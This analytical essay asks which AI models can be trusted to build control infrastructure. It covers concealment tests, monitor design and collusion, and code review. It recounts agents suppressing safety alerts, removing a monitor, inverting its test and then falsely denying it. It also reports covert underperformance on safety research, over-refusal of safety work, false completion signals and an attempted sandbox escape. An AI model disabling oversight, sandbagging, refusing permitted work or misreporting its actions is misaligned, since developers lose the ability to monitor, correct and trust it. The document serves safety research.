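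The number of days saved also affects how much risk of sabotage is worth taking. The earlier break-even chance of 10%, for a defect found after 40 weeks, assumed a saving of four weeks. Here, the frontier model saves only two working days, or 0.4 weeks, compared with a trusted model, so the break-even chance falls to 1%, or to 0.2% for a defect five times as bad as having no safeguard. Compared with people working without AI, the frontier model saves 17 days, and the break-even chances are 8.5% and 1.7%.

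Dropping the extra review for both models would widen the frontier model's lead over the trusted one to 12 days and raise the break-even chance of sabotage to 6%, or 1.2% for the worse defect. But less review would also raise the actual chance that sabotage gets through.

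## Whether a weaker model can be trusted and can do the job

The 100-day project assumed that the developer had a trusted model and that this model could write the component, but neither is certain. A developer might trust a model for any of four reasons, all of which can mislead: it can't plan much without writing its reasoning down, it is bad at concealing things, people have watched it work for a long time, or it passes alignment tests, which look for aims the developer did not intend.

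### Grounds for trust and how they fail

If a model has to write out its reasoning to plan anything complicated, a monitor can read the plan. This helps little with simple actions, which need no written plan, and it only works if someone or something reads the reasoning. Training can also weaken this safeguard, because a model whose reasoning is visible to the developer's grading process may learn to write whatever earns a good grade. According to Mowshowitz in thezvi, Anthropic disclosed in August that it had exposed its models' reasoning to this kind of pressure "quite a lot".

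Developers can directly test how well a model hides harmful actions. In one such test, SHADE-Arena, the model is instructed to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without looking suspicious. *Covert Capabilities*, a third-party digest of Anthropic's results, reports a success rate of about 4–5% for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to a few customers in April 2026. The rate was 0–3% for Opus 4.6 and under 1% for the smaller Sonnet 4.6.

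The weaker models scored low only when their reasoning was visible, because they wrote about the side task in it when given plenty of room to reason. When the reasoning was hidden, all the models did about equally well. If that holds outside the test, Sonnet 4.6 is a safer author than Mythos Preview only while someone reads Sonnet's reasoning. A developer that picks a weaker model but doesn't monitor it may gain very little.

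The UK AI Security Institute tested models' skill and their willingness to commit sabotage. IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Mythos Preview did not start any sabotage in these tests. When testers placed it partway through an act of sabotage, it continued at twice the rate of earlier models and usually tried to disguise what it was doing. The earlier models evidently continued some of the time too.

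A long record of monitored use is reassuring only if the monitoring would have caught misconduct. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), its April report on Mythos Preview, concedes that a misaligned model could in principle decide that getting caught is too risky and do nothing noticeable for months. Anthropic thought this very unlikely for any model no more capable than Opus 4.6. But Opus 4.6's record was incomplete at the time, because Anthropic didn't find the January incident involving an early version of the model until August.

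Even a complete record with no sabotage in it may be weaker evidence than it seems. After *n* independent trials without a failure, the true failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. A thousand clean pull requests put the rate of sabotage below 0.3% per pull request, provided reviewers would have noticed it. If a component takes 50 pull requests, the chance of sabotage in at least one of them could still be as high as 14%. To lower that bound to 1%, the developer would need about 15,000 clean pull requests. If the model sabotages only a particular kind of task, no number of clean pull requests on other tasks would be enough.

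Alignment tests don't require such a long wait, but a model may recognise them. TechRadar reports that Anthropic's researchers looked at signals inside Mythos Preview and found hidden awareness of being tested in 7.6% of interactions. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. The company also says that a model might deliberately do badly on a test of its abilities so that it is monitored less.

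An Anthropic experiment shows that test results can be misleading when a model recognises the test. The company trained an early version of Opus 4.8 to pursue high scores by any means. According to thezvi, the altered model cheated significantly less on impossible coding tasks when Anthropic presented them as a test for cheating. It often reasoned that not cheating was the desired behaviour in the test. Before this training, presenting the tasks this way had made no significant difference.

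Misalignment can also be too narrow for a general test to find. Qureshi summarises work by Owain Evans, who tried several ways to correct models after harmful training. The corrected models seemed almost entirely aligned in ordinary tests, but often misbehaved again when a prompt resembled the harmful training. A developer should therefore test a candidate on the work it will do, such as changing a monitor in the company's codebase, as well as on general questions.

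### Anthropic's case that its best models can't hide much

Anthropic claims that its frontier models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, much the same argument a developer would make about a weak model. Its August risk report covers Mythos 5 and Model 2, a somewhat stronger internal model that it doesn't plan to release. According to thezvi, the evidence is that these models do badly on tests of their ability to reason without visible text, leave things out of their written reasoning, disguise their actions, and misbehave only on selected occasions.

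Much of the report depends on this claim, as Anthropic acknowledges. For example, the company argues that its current models probably don't have severe hidden misalignment because earlier models showed no sign of it. That would be poor evidence if the earlier models could have hidden it. So the four grounds for trust are less independent than they look, because a developer that is wrong about concealment may also be wrong about the track record and the alignment tests.

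In April, Anthropic rated the overall risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". By August, its rating for misalignment was "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but chose the higher rating because it had become less certain of them, not because it had found that its models had learned to hide.

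Mowshowitz agrees that the claim about covert capabilities is probably true for now, but he has little confidence in the tests behind it, since a model with such capabilities might recognise the tests. He is inclined to call the overall risk "medium". He notes on thezvi that Anthropic separately rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", so the overall risk could hardly have been "very low".

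Anthropic's view has some outside support. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, a post for METR, says current models still seem relatively bad at hiding misconduct from human reviewers, and that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in reasoning and logs. However, that sample would not include incidents that left no evidence. Rein still wants developers to treat the systems that record and display agents' activity as security-critical.

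If Anthropic is right, its frontier models come close to meeting the usual condition for a trusted model, and a developer that chooses a weaker one gives up ability for a small gain in safety. The SHADE-Arena results give a rough estimate of that gain. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of trying to plant a defect and, if it tries, succeeds as often as it did in the test. The chance of a hidden defect is then about 0.5% for Mythos Preview and at most 0.1% for Sonnet 4.6, a difference of at least 0.4 percentage points.

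In the 100-day project, the break-even chance was 1% for a defect as bad as having no safeguard, and 0.2% for a defect five times as bad. On these numbers, the frontier model would be acceptable in the milder case but not in the worse one. However, the 10% is an invented figure. Hiding a flaw from code reviewers is also a different skill from hiding a side task from a monitor, and Anthropic has already corrected a similar result for Opus 4.6.

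Using a weaker model also leaves a margin for error. The jump in ability from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was larger than between previous releases, so Anthropic gave less weight to its good experience with earlier models. Anthropic also lists the possibility that relevant abilities and tendencies will change suddenly with scale. A developer that accepts this reasoning could sensibly trust Opus 4.6 but not Mythos Preview. A more cautious developer might trust only models weaker than Opus 4.6, because METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but thought parts of Anthropic's case were weak without more analysis and experiments.

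### A strong or a weak monitor

The developer also has to choose a model for the running monitor, and OpenAI and Anthropic have chosen differently. In March 2026, OpenAI described using its strongest model. Anthropic's August report, as quoted in thezvi, describes two main monitors for internal use, both weaker than Mythos 5 and Model 2. One, Opus 4.6, reads a large share of what agents write. The other, the newer Opus 4.8, also reads the instructions the agents received, but for only a quarter of the potentially important actions in the most common coding tools.

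A strong monitor is more likely to understand what a capable agent is doing. But a weak one usually costs less to run, so it can read more, and the developer may have better grounds to trust it. The table uses invented numbers to compare some ways to combine the two, assuming that the weaker monitor catches 70% of the harmful actions it reads, the stronger one catches 90%, and their misses are independent.

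| Arrangement | Harmful actions caught |
|---|---|
| Stronger monitor reads a random quarter | 22.5% |
| Stronger monitor reads only what the weaker one flags | 63% |
| Weaker monitor reads everything | 70% |
| Weaker monitor reads everything, and stronger one also reads a random quarter | 77% |
| Stronger monitor reads everything | 90% |

When the stronger monitor checks the weaker one's flags, the two together catch less than the weaker one alone, but they spare people many false alarms. In October 2024 Anthropic (2026) described a plan of this kind for catching customers' misuse. Claude 3 Haiku would scan first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would look closely at anything suspicious.

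The stronger monitor is the best choice in the table if the developer can afford it and it monitors honestly. If there is a chance *c* that it would deliberately let harmful actions through, it catches an expected 90% × (1 − *c*) of them, which falls below the weaker monitor's 70% once *c* exceeds 22%. Few people would put the chance that high for a frontier model in general.

But *c* should be the chance given that the agent is doing harm. If the agent is cutting corners to finish a task, a copy of the same model acting as monitor may well report it. If the agent is working against its developer, the copy probably has the same aims, and *c* could be far above 22%. Lynch and colleagues found frontier models in simulations mislabelling transcripts to influence what happened afterwards, which is close to what a dishonest monitor would do. OpenAI's choice is therefore better for catching corner-cutting,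 and Anthropic's gives more protection against collusion. A developer worried about both could run both kinds of monitor and have a person review any case where the monitors disagree.

The choice of model may matter less than how the system filters alerts. Mowshowitz thought the first stage of Anthropic's system performed very well in tests. The second stage, which decides which alerts people see, cut false alarms by a factor of about 185. But in two of the tests it also discarded most of the real problems, and a stronger first-stage monitor wouldn't prevent that.

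### What a weaker author gives up

METR's 50% time horizon gives a rough idea of how much less a weaker model could do. It is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, put the horizon at 214 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026, had a horizon of at least 16 hours.

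Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 4.5 times as long as GPT-5's, but METR changed its calculations between the two measurements. A correction in March cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. If it cut GPT-5's by the full 20%, to 171 minutes, Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 5.6 times as long. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the exact ratio is unknown.

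A model with a 16-hour horizon would fail half the time on two days of work, so having that horizon doesn't mean that it can safely take on such work. Suppose, for illustration, that the odds of success halve whenever a task becomes twice as long. A model with a horizon of *H* hours then has an *H*/(*H* + *t*) chance of succeeding at a task of *t* hours.

| Time a skilled person would need | Chance of success with a 214-minute horizon | Chance of success with a 16-hour horizon |
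|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 78% | 94% |
| 4 hours | 47% | 80% |
| 24 hours (three working days) | 13% | 40% |
| 40 hours (five working days) | 8% | 29% |

Neither model could work unsupervised on a safeguard that takes several days, but the developer could have a person divide the work into smaller pieces. With 24 one-hour pieces, the weaker model would get about five wrong at the first attempt, and the stronger one between one and two. Redoing the extra pieces adds little work if someone can tell which pieces are wrong. Dividing the work well also takes time and a good understanding of the whole system.

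This creates a problem for dividing control infrastructure by component, because the sorting rule gives trusted models some of the components whose defects people can't easily see, and a weaker model's honest mistakes would be hardest to find there. Having a trusted model write the alert ranking makes sense if the developer can plant events to test it. If a component has no good outside test, a person who knows the system is the better choice to write it, perhaps with the trusted model reviewing the result.

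A weaker model also may not admit that it has failed. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes a general tendency for current models to try to look as if they have performed well, sometimes at the expense of other objectives. A trusted model with this tendency might report that a component is complete without mentioning unhandled cases that a person would have pointed out.

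Frontier models also struggle with some of the work. Anthropic's CoBench measures how often a model can find the root cause of a problem that the company has already solved. It leaves out problems that Mythos Preview solves reliably. Zvi Mowshowitz gives scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for Model 2, while Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. Mowshowitz wanted to know how Opus 4.8 scores, which would be a more useful comparison for a developer choosing a trusted author.

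GPT-5 is an old model by late 2026 standards, so a developer that trusts a newer model would give up less than the table suggests. However, the case for harmlessness is weakest for the most capable candidates.

### Older models, other companies' models and open weights

An older model from the same company is usually the easiest to study, because the developer knows how it trained the model, can read its reasoning and may have a year or more of records. But the older model may share the newer one's blind spots. Anthropic relies on a similarity between its successive models when it argues that good behaviour in earlier ones is evidence about Mythos Preview. That similarity also makes an earlier Claude more likely to overlook a flaw that a later one introduces.

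Another company's model has less in common with the agents it would restrain, and wouldn't be writing safeguards against copies of itself. However, the developer would know much less about it, because it couldn't inspect the model's training and might not be allowed to see its raw reasoning. Not seeing the reasoning would be a serious loss if weak models are bad at concealment mainly because they write their plans down. The developer would also be sending a competitor the code for its safeguards, unless it could run the model on its own machines.

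If a developer uses an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, it can read all of the model's reasoning, examine its internals and keep using exactly the same version. But the developer may know little about the model's training data, and someone could have poisoned that data to create a backdoor. Anthropic can't rule this out even for its own models.

Independence is also a matter of degree. Companies train on much of the same public text, and some models are trained on another model's answers, a process called distillation. A distilled model may copy the original model's mistakes along with its skills. If an open-weight model learned mostly from Claude's answers, using it to check Claude's code might add little more than using an older Claude. Shared data doesn't make two models identical, though. Lynch and colleagues also found alignment failures in models from across the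 industry, so a model from a different company won't necessarily behave better.

A developer can measure some of this overlap. Suppose it gives two models 1,000 pieces of code, each with a known flaw, and each model misses 100 flaws. If their misses were independent, they would both miss about ten of the same flaws. If they both miss the same 40, the correlation is (0.04 − 0.01)/0.09, or about 0.33, and the second model adds much less protection than an independent one would. The developer could compare an older model, a competitor's model and an open-weight model this way before choosing. But the test measures only shared mistakes, and two models that make different mistakes could still have the same reason to hide something.

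### Can more models become trusted?

A model gets a longer track record as it ages, but it doesn't get worse at concealment. Mythos Preview will be as capable when it is old as it is now. If a developer trusts only models that are too weak to deceive it, its best trusted model will stay at roughly the same level while frontier models improve, and it will give up more capability each year by refusing to use them. Better monitoring could raise that level somewhat by making deception harder.

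To go much further, the developer needs evidence about a model's aims. Examining the model's internals could provide it without relying on what the model writes. The internal signals that revealed Mythos Preview's hidden awareness of tests are an early example. Anthropic says such work on its recent models gives it further reassurance, but that it has done only a limited amount.

A developer can also deliberately train some models to be misaligned to see whether its tests catch them. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that a frontier model is misaligned. If the tests catch 80% of misaligned models and never flag an aligned one, a pass lowers the chance to about 2%. To get to 1%, the tests would have to catch 91%. These figures are useful only if natural misalignment resembles the kind the developer created. In Anthropic's experiments, small changes to its normal training did not readily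 produce subtle misalignment. This is mildly reassuring about accidental misalignment, but it also means that subtle cases are hard to create for testing. The models in those experiments were also much weaker than Mythos Preview.

A developer can also lose trust in a model it once trusted. In August, according to thezvi, Anthropic changed its rating of the risk in February from "very low" to "low", and one of its main models in February was Opus 4.6, which it now uses as a monitor. The change was not a finding against Opus 4.6. But if a developer does stop trusting a model, it will need to know which parts of its control infrastructure that model wrote or reviewed, so that people can check them again.

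## Whether frontier models weaken the safeguards they work on

The break-even calculations had to use invented probabilities that a frontier model would damage a safeguard, but some real evidence appeared in late 2026. On 20 October, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened safety monitoring while doing ordinary programming. Two weeks later, it reported that its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, covertly does worse work on safety research. OpenAI hasn't found that either problem came from a plan to undermine oversight, but people who had asked for the work sometimes got a misleading account of it.

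### The October cases

On 3 October an OpenAI researcher asked an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol to turn employees' feedback on Slack into evaluation tasks, and told it not to post anything there. After another 82 messages, according to smartmania's Czech report *Agent OpenAI vyhodil z kódu bezpečnostní monitoring a pak to před programátorem*, the agent was repairing the software that produced the tasks because its monitor had stalled.

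Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes how the agent first decided that the ban on messages didn't cover automatic safety alerts. Its subagent, which worked under its direction, agreed and warned against silencing them. The main agent then reversed its decision and had the subagent suppress the alerts. The monitor kept recording its findings, but the alerts no longer reached anyone. The agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages, without mentioning that the alerts were off.

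Three days later, a user asked a GPT-6 Astra agent to copy part of a reference program into their own code without changing their existing tools. The user's code had a monitor, which the reference program lacked. Another agent had told Astra never to disable the monitor, but Astra softened this to monitoring "as appropriate" to the reference when it gave the job to a subagent. Both agents took the softer wording as permission to remove the monitor. They also replaced a test that required monitoring with one that required its absence.

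Astra reported the job complete without mentioning the monitor. When the user asked whether it had removed one, it replied, "I did not remove an enabled monitor from it", as quoted in The News International's *OpenAI admits AI agents weakened internal safety monitors and falsely denied it*. Astra may have included the word "enabled" to make its answer technically correct, but OpenAI called the statement untrue. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at the company, called it a lie in a post quoted in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied*.

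The reversed test made this case worse than the hypothetical migration described earlier, in which the model only loosened a test. An engineer who later noticed that the monitor was missing and restored it would see the new test fail, and might conclude that someone had left the monitor out on purpose.

Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* noted that neither case led to a break-in at another organisation, but both models were already available to the public. No automatic system stopped either run, and OpenAI gave neither case its highest severity rating, the only one that immediately pages the security team.

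OpenAI requires an automated reviewer, Auto-Review, for all internal use of its coding agent Codex, and has since given it specific instructions to block attempts to disable monitoring. The company also plans to require a safety case for the monitoring of every category of workload, and to automatically shut down any workload that falls short.

This seems harder to enforce in evaluations. According to smartmania, Codex's own monitoring runs in the service that handles requests to the model, where an agent can't reach it. In evaluations, OpenAI doesn't require monitoring for weaker models such as GPT-6 Luna, so presumably the software has to allow unmonitored runs, and a stronger model can use that option too. A developer that exempts its trusted models from monitoring should keep the exemption where its untrusted models can't edit it.

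### Obedience, ignorance or avoidance

OpenAI says it doesn't "yet have a satisfying explanation" for either case. The agents considered whether to keep the safeguards but "interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them", according to the company, quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

Perhaps the agents followed their instructions too literally. A ban on Slack messages covers alerts if the agent ignores the ban's purpose, and code that matches a reference without a monitor won't have a monitor. Training could encourage this. thezvi describes an earlier model that OpenAI had trained to keep working for long periods without giving up. The model took this to include trying to escape its sandbox when it reached the limits. In the Sol case, the stalled monitor was an obstacle to finishing the job. But excessive obedience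 doesn't fully explain the Astra case, because Astra also had a clear instruction to leave the monitor on.

The agents may not have understood why monitoring matters. Sol's subagent objected to silencing the alerts, so the main agent had access to the relevant knowledge, but it may have given the warning too little weight compared with a person's direct request.

The most worrying possibility is that the models tend to avoid monitoring and look for reasons to justify doing so. This fits the order of events, since Sol reached the right answer and then abandoned it, while Astra weakened a clear rule before passing it on. However, the monitor that Astra removed was in the user's code, so removing it did not obviously give Astra more freedom. The false denial could also come from the more general tendency that Redwood Research described, in which models try to make their work look successful.

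Both agents erred toward less monitoring, but two cases are weak evidence of a pattern. A misalignment report would be unlikely to include an agent that misread its instructions and left an unnecessary monitor running, so the published cases would look one-sided even if agents erred in both directions.

OpenAI plans three kinds of test, including paired evaluations. In these, it could give agents the same job twice, once with a safety monitor in the code and once with another component that the instructions seem to exclude, such as a tool that records loading times. If agents dropped the monitor in 16 of 200 runs and the timing tool in only 4, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance, and a specific problem with monitoring would be more plausible. If they dropped both at similar rates, that would suggest they are too obedient.

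The company also plans to restart agents from the same point in a task and see how they continue. If most continuations of the Sol conversation ended with the alerts off, something in the conversation was probably pushing the agent toward that outcome, and researchers could remove one instruction at a time to find it. Finally, the company plans to examine the models' internal activations, the numbers they compute while working, though these can be hard to interpret.

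### Covert underperformance on safety research

OpenAI had already used a paired test on a related problem. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese report on the study OpenAI published on 4 November, the company's researchers first noticed the problem on 20 August, two weeks before Astra's launch. The model was doing strangely poor work on safety research. It added unnecessary preliminary steps, abandoned solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused itself. One project to measure sabotage by models made no progress for days, then moved quickly once the researcher switched to another model.

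For the test, OpenAI wrote pairs of programming tasks with the same technical content, changing only the names, comments and documentation so that one version looked like safety research and the other like research to make models more capable. A hidden checklist measured how much of each task the model completed. According to results quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Astra completed about 10% of the checklist items in the safety version and about 16% in the other, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

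Most of Astra's gap remained when OpenAI excluded runs in which the model openly refused or wrote down a decision to hold back.

| Runs that OpenAI counted | Gap between the two versions |
|---|---|
| All runs | 6 percentage points |
| Without open refusals | 5 |
| Also without runs whose reasoning stated a decision to hide that help was being withheld | 4.7 |
| Also without runs whose reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt | 0.75 |

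A monitor that looked only for a stated decision to withhold help would therefore miss most of the problem. Looking for ethical doubts would find more of it but would also flag much honest work, since 7.9% of Astra's reasoning on real safety tasks at OpenAI contained such a doubt. The last row also doesn't prove that doubts cause poor work, because the tasks that raise doubts may differ from the others in ways that affect how much the model completes.

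OpenAI searched a large body of Astra's reasoning and found no evidence that the model was hiding its abilities or strategically obstructing safety research. The company considers excessive caution the simplest explanation, but can't rule out motives that the model never wrote down. Williams similarly suggested that the model finds these tasks "sketchy" but doesn't want to refuse openly. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon thought the model was uncomfortable with jobs such as training other models to break their own rules. The researcher Neel Nanda replied that an aligned model would tell the user it didn't want to help.

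For a developer, Nanda's distinction probably matters more than the motive. After an open refusal, the developer can find another author in a few minutes. Covert underperformance can waste days, and may leave researchers believing that a method doesn't work or that a model is less capable than it is. In one case, Astra left an automated grader's reasoning out of a dataset and decided not to mention the omission. In other cases, it filtered test cases out of safety evaluations, which could make an unsafe model look safer.

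These examples suggest that the problem is more likely to affect tests of control infrastructure than the infrastructure itself. An alert service contains nothing that looks unethical, but a control evaluation involves writing instructions for a misbehaving model, and planting events involves imitating misconduct. A model with Astra's scruples might do either job badly without saying so.

The problem also weakens the argument from speed. In the 100-day project, the frontier model needed eight days to write the code. If it got 37.5% less done per day, as the fall from 16% to 10% would imply, it would need 12.8 days, and the project would take about 88 days instead of 83. That is longer than the 85 days the project would take with the trusted model. The calculation is rough because a test checklist is a poor measure of speed on a real component. But the frontier model was only two days ahead,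 so even a smaller slowdown could put it behind.

OpenAI has some evidence about the cause. The gap was close to zero at the start of Astra's reinforcement learning and grew to six points during it. In some tests, one of the automated graders used in that training gave relatively better marks to covert underperformance than to open refusal or full completion. Training with such a grader could make a model refuse less openly without making it more willing to help, but OpenAI hasn't established that this happened. A dataset used in supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns from examples, may also have contributed, because models trained on it became more likely to invent limits on their permissions.

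*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work.

### Tests for deliberate sabotage

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute looked more directly for deliberate sabotage in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They tested four models from 2025: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5. Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company, with tools that closely imitated those of Anthropic's coding agent. Another model played the user and made up the results of the assistant's tool calls.

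The assistant had to change, improve or monitor an AI model's behaviour. In some scenarios that model was the assistant itself, so it stood to lose something if the work succeeded. One activity, choosing monitors to flag problems in a model's real-world use, was close to work on control infrastructure. Others included writing training data and summarising experiments. In every task, the assistant could do poor work in ways that would leave the model under study less changed, or closer to the assistant's own values.

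The institute found no confirmed sabotage. An automated grader flagged a small share of runs, but human reviewers judged every flagged run they sampled to be a false alarm. Usually the assistant had made a choice that wasn't the best one but gave a reasonable justification for it.

Open refusal was the more common problem. Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5 often declined to help with safety research, for example when the aim was to make a model less inclined to preserve itself or to report wrongdoing. Sometimes they said that an AI shouldn't take part in its own training without proper human oversight. Sonnet 4.5 even refused to help the institute's staff format some text about the test scenarios. Opus 4.1 refused much less often, and GPT-5 didn't refuse in this way.

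When no user was present, the two models that refused most often also frequently signalled that they had completed tasks they had not attempted. An automated system that checks only for this signal could treat an unwritten safeguard as finished.

These results are mildly reassuring about the models' intent. However, the institute acknowledges that a model might sabotage research only when it is very confident that nobody will catch it. The models also sometimes mentioned that they might be in a test. Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3% of cases when it reasoned before answering, and the early Opus 4.5 in 17.1%. The institute couldn't read GPT-5's reasoning, so it knows less about whether that model suspected a test.

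The clean result is also consistent with OpenAI's October cases. The institute's scenarios gave models a reason to resist the work and looked for signs of resistance, whereas Sol and Astra damaged safeguards during routine jobs that gave them no obvious reason to resist. To catch that kind of damage, a tester would have to assign models many ordinary repairs and migrations and count how often the safeguards stay intact.

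### Why intent still matters

Astra's migration left a gap in the user's program, and someone has to restore the monitor and the test whether the cause was a mistake or sabotage. But the developer's response to the model should depend on the cause.

| Explanation | What a paired test should show | What would probably help |
|---|---|---|
| The model takes instructions too literally | It drops monitors and comparable ordinary components equally often | Clearer instructions, and settings that no instruction can override |
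| The model doesn't understand why monitoring matters | It drops fewer monitors after reading an explanation | A standing explanation in its instructions, and training examples |
| The model is uneasy about safety work | It does worse when the same task looks like safety research | Permission to refuse openly, and another author for those tasks |
| The model tends to avoid monitoring | It drops more monitors than other components, whatever the explanation | Taking the model off the work and checking what it wrote before |

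Telling an agent that has misread its task to be careful can make the problem worse. When OpenAI gave Astra this instruction, the gap between the two versions of the tasks grew from six points to about nine. If a model is already too cautious, asking for more caution is unlikely to help. If it were deliberately avoiding oversight, the same instruction would probably either have no effect or teach it which tasks people were watching.

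Sabotage would also take much more work to remedy than an honest mistake. After a mistake, the developer can look for the same error elsewhere and keep using the model. If the model had sabotaged the code, the developer would have to suspect everything it had written, including the tests that seemed to show the rest was sound. In the earlier example, frontier models wrote 85,000 lines of control infrastructure. At 200 lines an hour, an invented figure, one engineer would need 425 hours to reread them, or nearly 11 working weeks.

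Training a model on its honest mistakes should reduce them. If the model is instead withholding effort, penalising the visible cases may leave the hidden ones. Williams pointed to Astra as an example of how misalignment may get harder to detect as developers reduce the forms they can see.

OpenAI can protect its monitors without settling the question of intent, but the explanation matters for deciding which model should write the next one.

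### The missing rate

To decide whether to replace a frontier model with a weaker one, a developer would want to know how many times each model weakens a safeguard per thousand safeguard-related tasks, and how often it discloses this. Neither figure appears to be available for any frontier model or its potential replacements.

We can't calculate a rate from the October cases because OpenAI hasn't said how many comparable jobs its agents did. Two cases would be 2 per thousand if the agents did 1,000 such jobs that week, but 0.02 per thousand if they did 100,000. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) relays OpenAI's warning that its misalignment reports describe individual instances and aren't evidence of how often misalignment occurs.

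The closest figure comes from the Astra study. In employees' everyday use of Codex, Astra's reasoning included an explicit decision to withhold help without telling the user in 2.5 per thousand safety and alignment requests, compared with 1.1 per thousand for capabilities research. OpenAI thinks the first figure may be a lower bound, because in its experiments the model often did worse without writing down any decision. But the figure covers all kinds of safety research, and withholding help doesn't always weaken a safeguard.

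*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used an AI judge to estimate how often agents working on ordinary software engage in severe "monitor evasion", in which they weaken monitoring or review without the user's permission. The judge found this in 1.9% of 4,990 public coding sessions. It found none in 3,671 sessions from the research organisation Transluce, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.08%. The difference suggests that the rate depends heavily on who is using the agents and for what, so a developer can't assume that either figure applies to its own safeguards.

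Even Astra's low rate of 2.5 per thousand could matter for a large component. Over 50 requests, the chance of at least one silent decision to withhold help would be about 12%, if the requests were independent. If one such decision in ten left a lasting defect that review missed, the chance of a defect would be about 1.2%, slightly above the 1% at which the frontier model stopped being worth its two-day lead in the 100-day project. The developer would still have to subtract the trusted model's own rate, which nobody has measured.

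General alignment scores are a poor guide to whether a model will weaken the safeguards it works on. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions, but only Astra did worse when a task looked like safety research. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, criticised OpenAI for launching Astra as the world's most aligned model when it knew that the most important evidence for this was questionable. A developer choosing which of the two models should write safeguards would have to decide which result was more relevant.

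Published incidents could also make weak models look better than they are. If OpenAI doesn't require monitoring of GPT-6 Luna in evaluations, it is less likely to notice when Luna drops a safeguard. A fair comparison would need the same monitoring for weak and frontier models.

A developer would also need about 14,000 tasks for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one between 2.5 and 1.1 per thousand, at the usual 5% significance level. Few companies are likely to have changed their monitors and permission systems that often. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* gives further reasons why it is hard to calculate rates from real use. Users and tasks keep changing, monitors miss things, and safeguards that block an action prevent researchers from seeing what the model would have done next.

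One partial solution is to have different models continue a fixed set of real conversations from the same point. OpenAI already does this, using another model to simulate the results of the agent's tool calls. A developer could build such a set from its past repairs and migrations of safeguards, run each one many times, and include weaker models. The results might still differ from real work because models can detect that the tools are simulated. A test could even overstate the problem, since OpenAI found that models that reason a lot about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. But it also found that models with better test scores tended to behave better in real use, so the comparison between a frontier model and a weaker one may be more reliable than either model's measured rate of weakening safeguards.

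## Whether code review would catch a weakened safeguard

Nobody knows how often frontier models weaken the safeguards they work on, so a developer that lets them write control infrastructure depends heavily on review to catch weakened safeguards. Reviewers are fairly good at noticing a line that looks wrong, but a safeguard that is weak because the author left something out may contain no such line.

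### What a reviewer sees

A pull request usually gives the reviewer a description of the change, automated test results, and a diff. The diff shows the lines the author added or removed, with a few unchanged lines around them. The reviewer can also open the rest of the codebase, but has to choose to do so.

In the hypothetical migration described earlier, the main part of the new launcher might look like this in the diff:

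```
+ def start_job(job):
+     machine = find_free_machine(job.size)
+     machine.load(job)
+     machine.run(job)
```

Each of these lines is correct. The old launcher also had a line that attached a monitor before the job ran, but it is in another file that the pull request doesn't touch. A reviewer will notice the missing line only if they remember the old launcher or know that every job must have a monitor.

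A diff gives more help with some kinds of damage than with others.

| How the safeguard gets weaker | What the diff shows | What the reviewer has to know |
|---|---|---|
| A check uses the wrong list of permissions | The faulty line | Which list is right |
| The author deletes a check | The deleted line | Why the check was there |
| New code lacks a check that the old code has | Only new lines, all of them correct | That the old code has the check |
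| A new setting stops a check from running | One changed value | Which checks depend on that setting |

### How often people find security flaws

The closest experiment on missing protections is Braz, Fregnan and colleagues' *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021). They asked 146 people, most with at least three years of professional experience, to review about 140 lines of code for managing employees' holidays. Each person saw one of two versions, neither of which checked what the user had typed in. One pasted the input straight into a database query, which lets an attacker add commands to the query. The other let an employee buy a negative number of holiday days and receive money for them.

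Of the 80 people who reviewed the database version, 52 (65%) found the flaw. Only 14 of the other 66 (21%) noticed that nothing ruled out negative numbers. Both versions lacked a check, but the database version also contained a line that looks suspicious to anyone who has seen the attack before. Textbooks teach that attack, so reviewers' familiarity with it may explain as much of the gap as the visible line does. A missing monitor leaves no suspicious line and is not a well-known flaw, so it is probably closer to the missing check for negative numbers.

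The researchers then told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what it was. Sixty of the 80 people who had missed it the first time still didn't find it.

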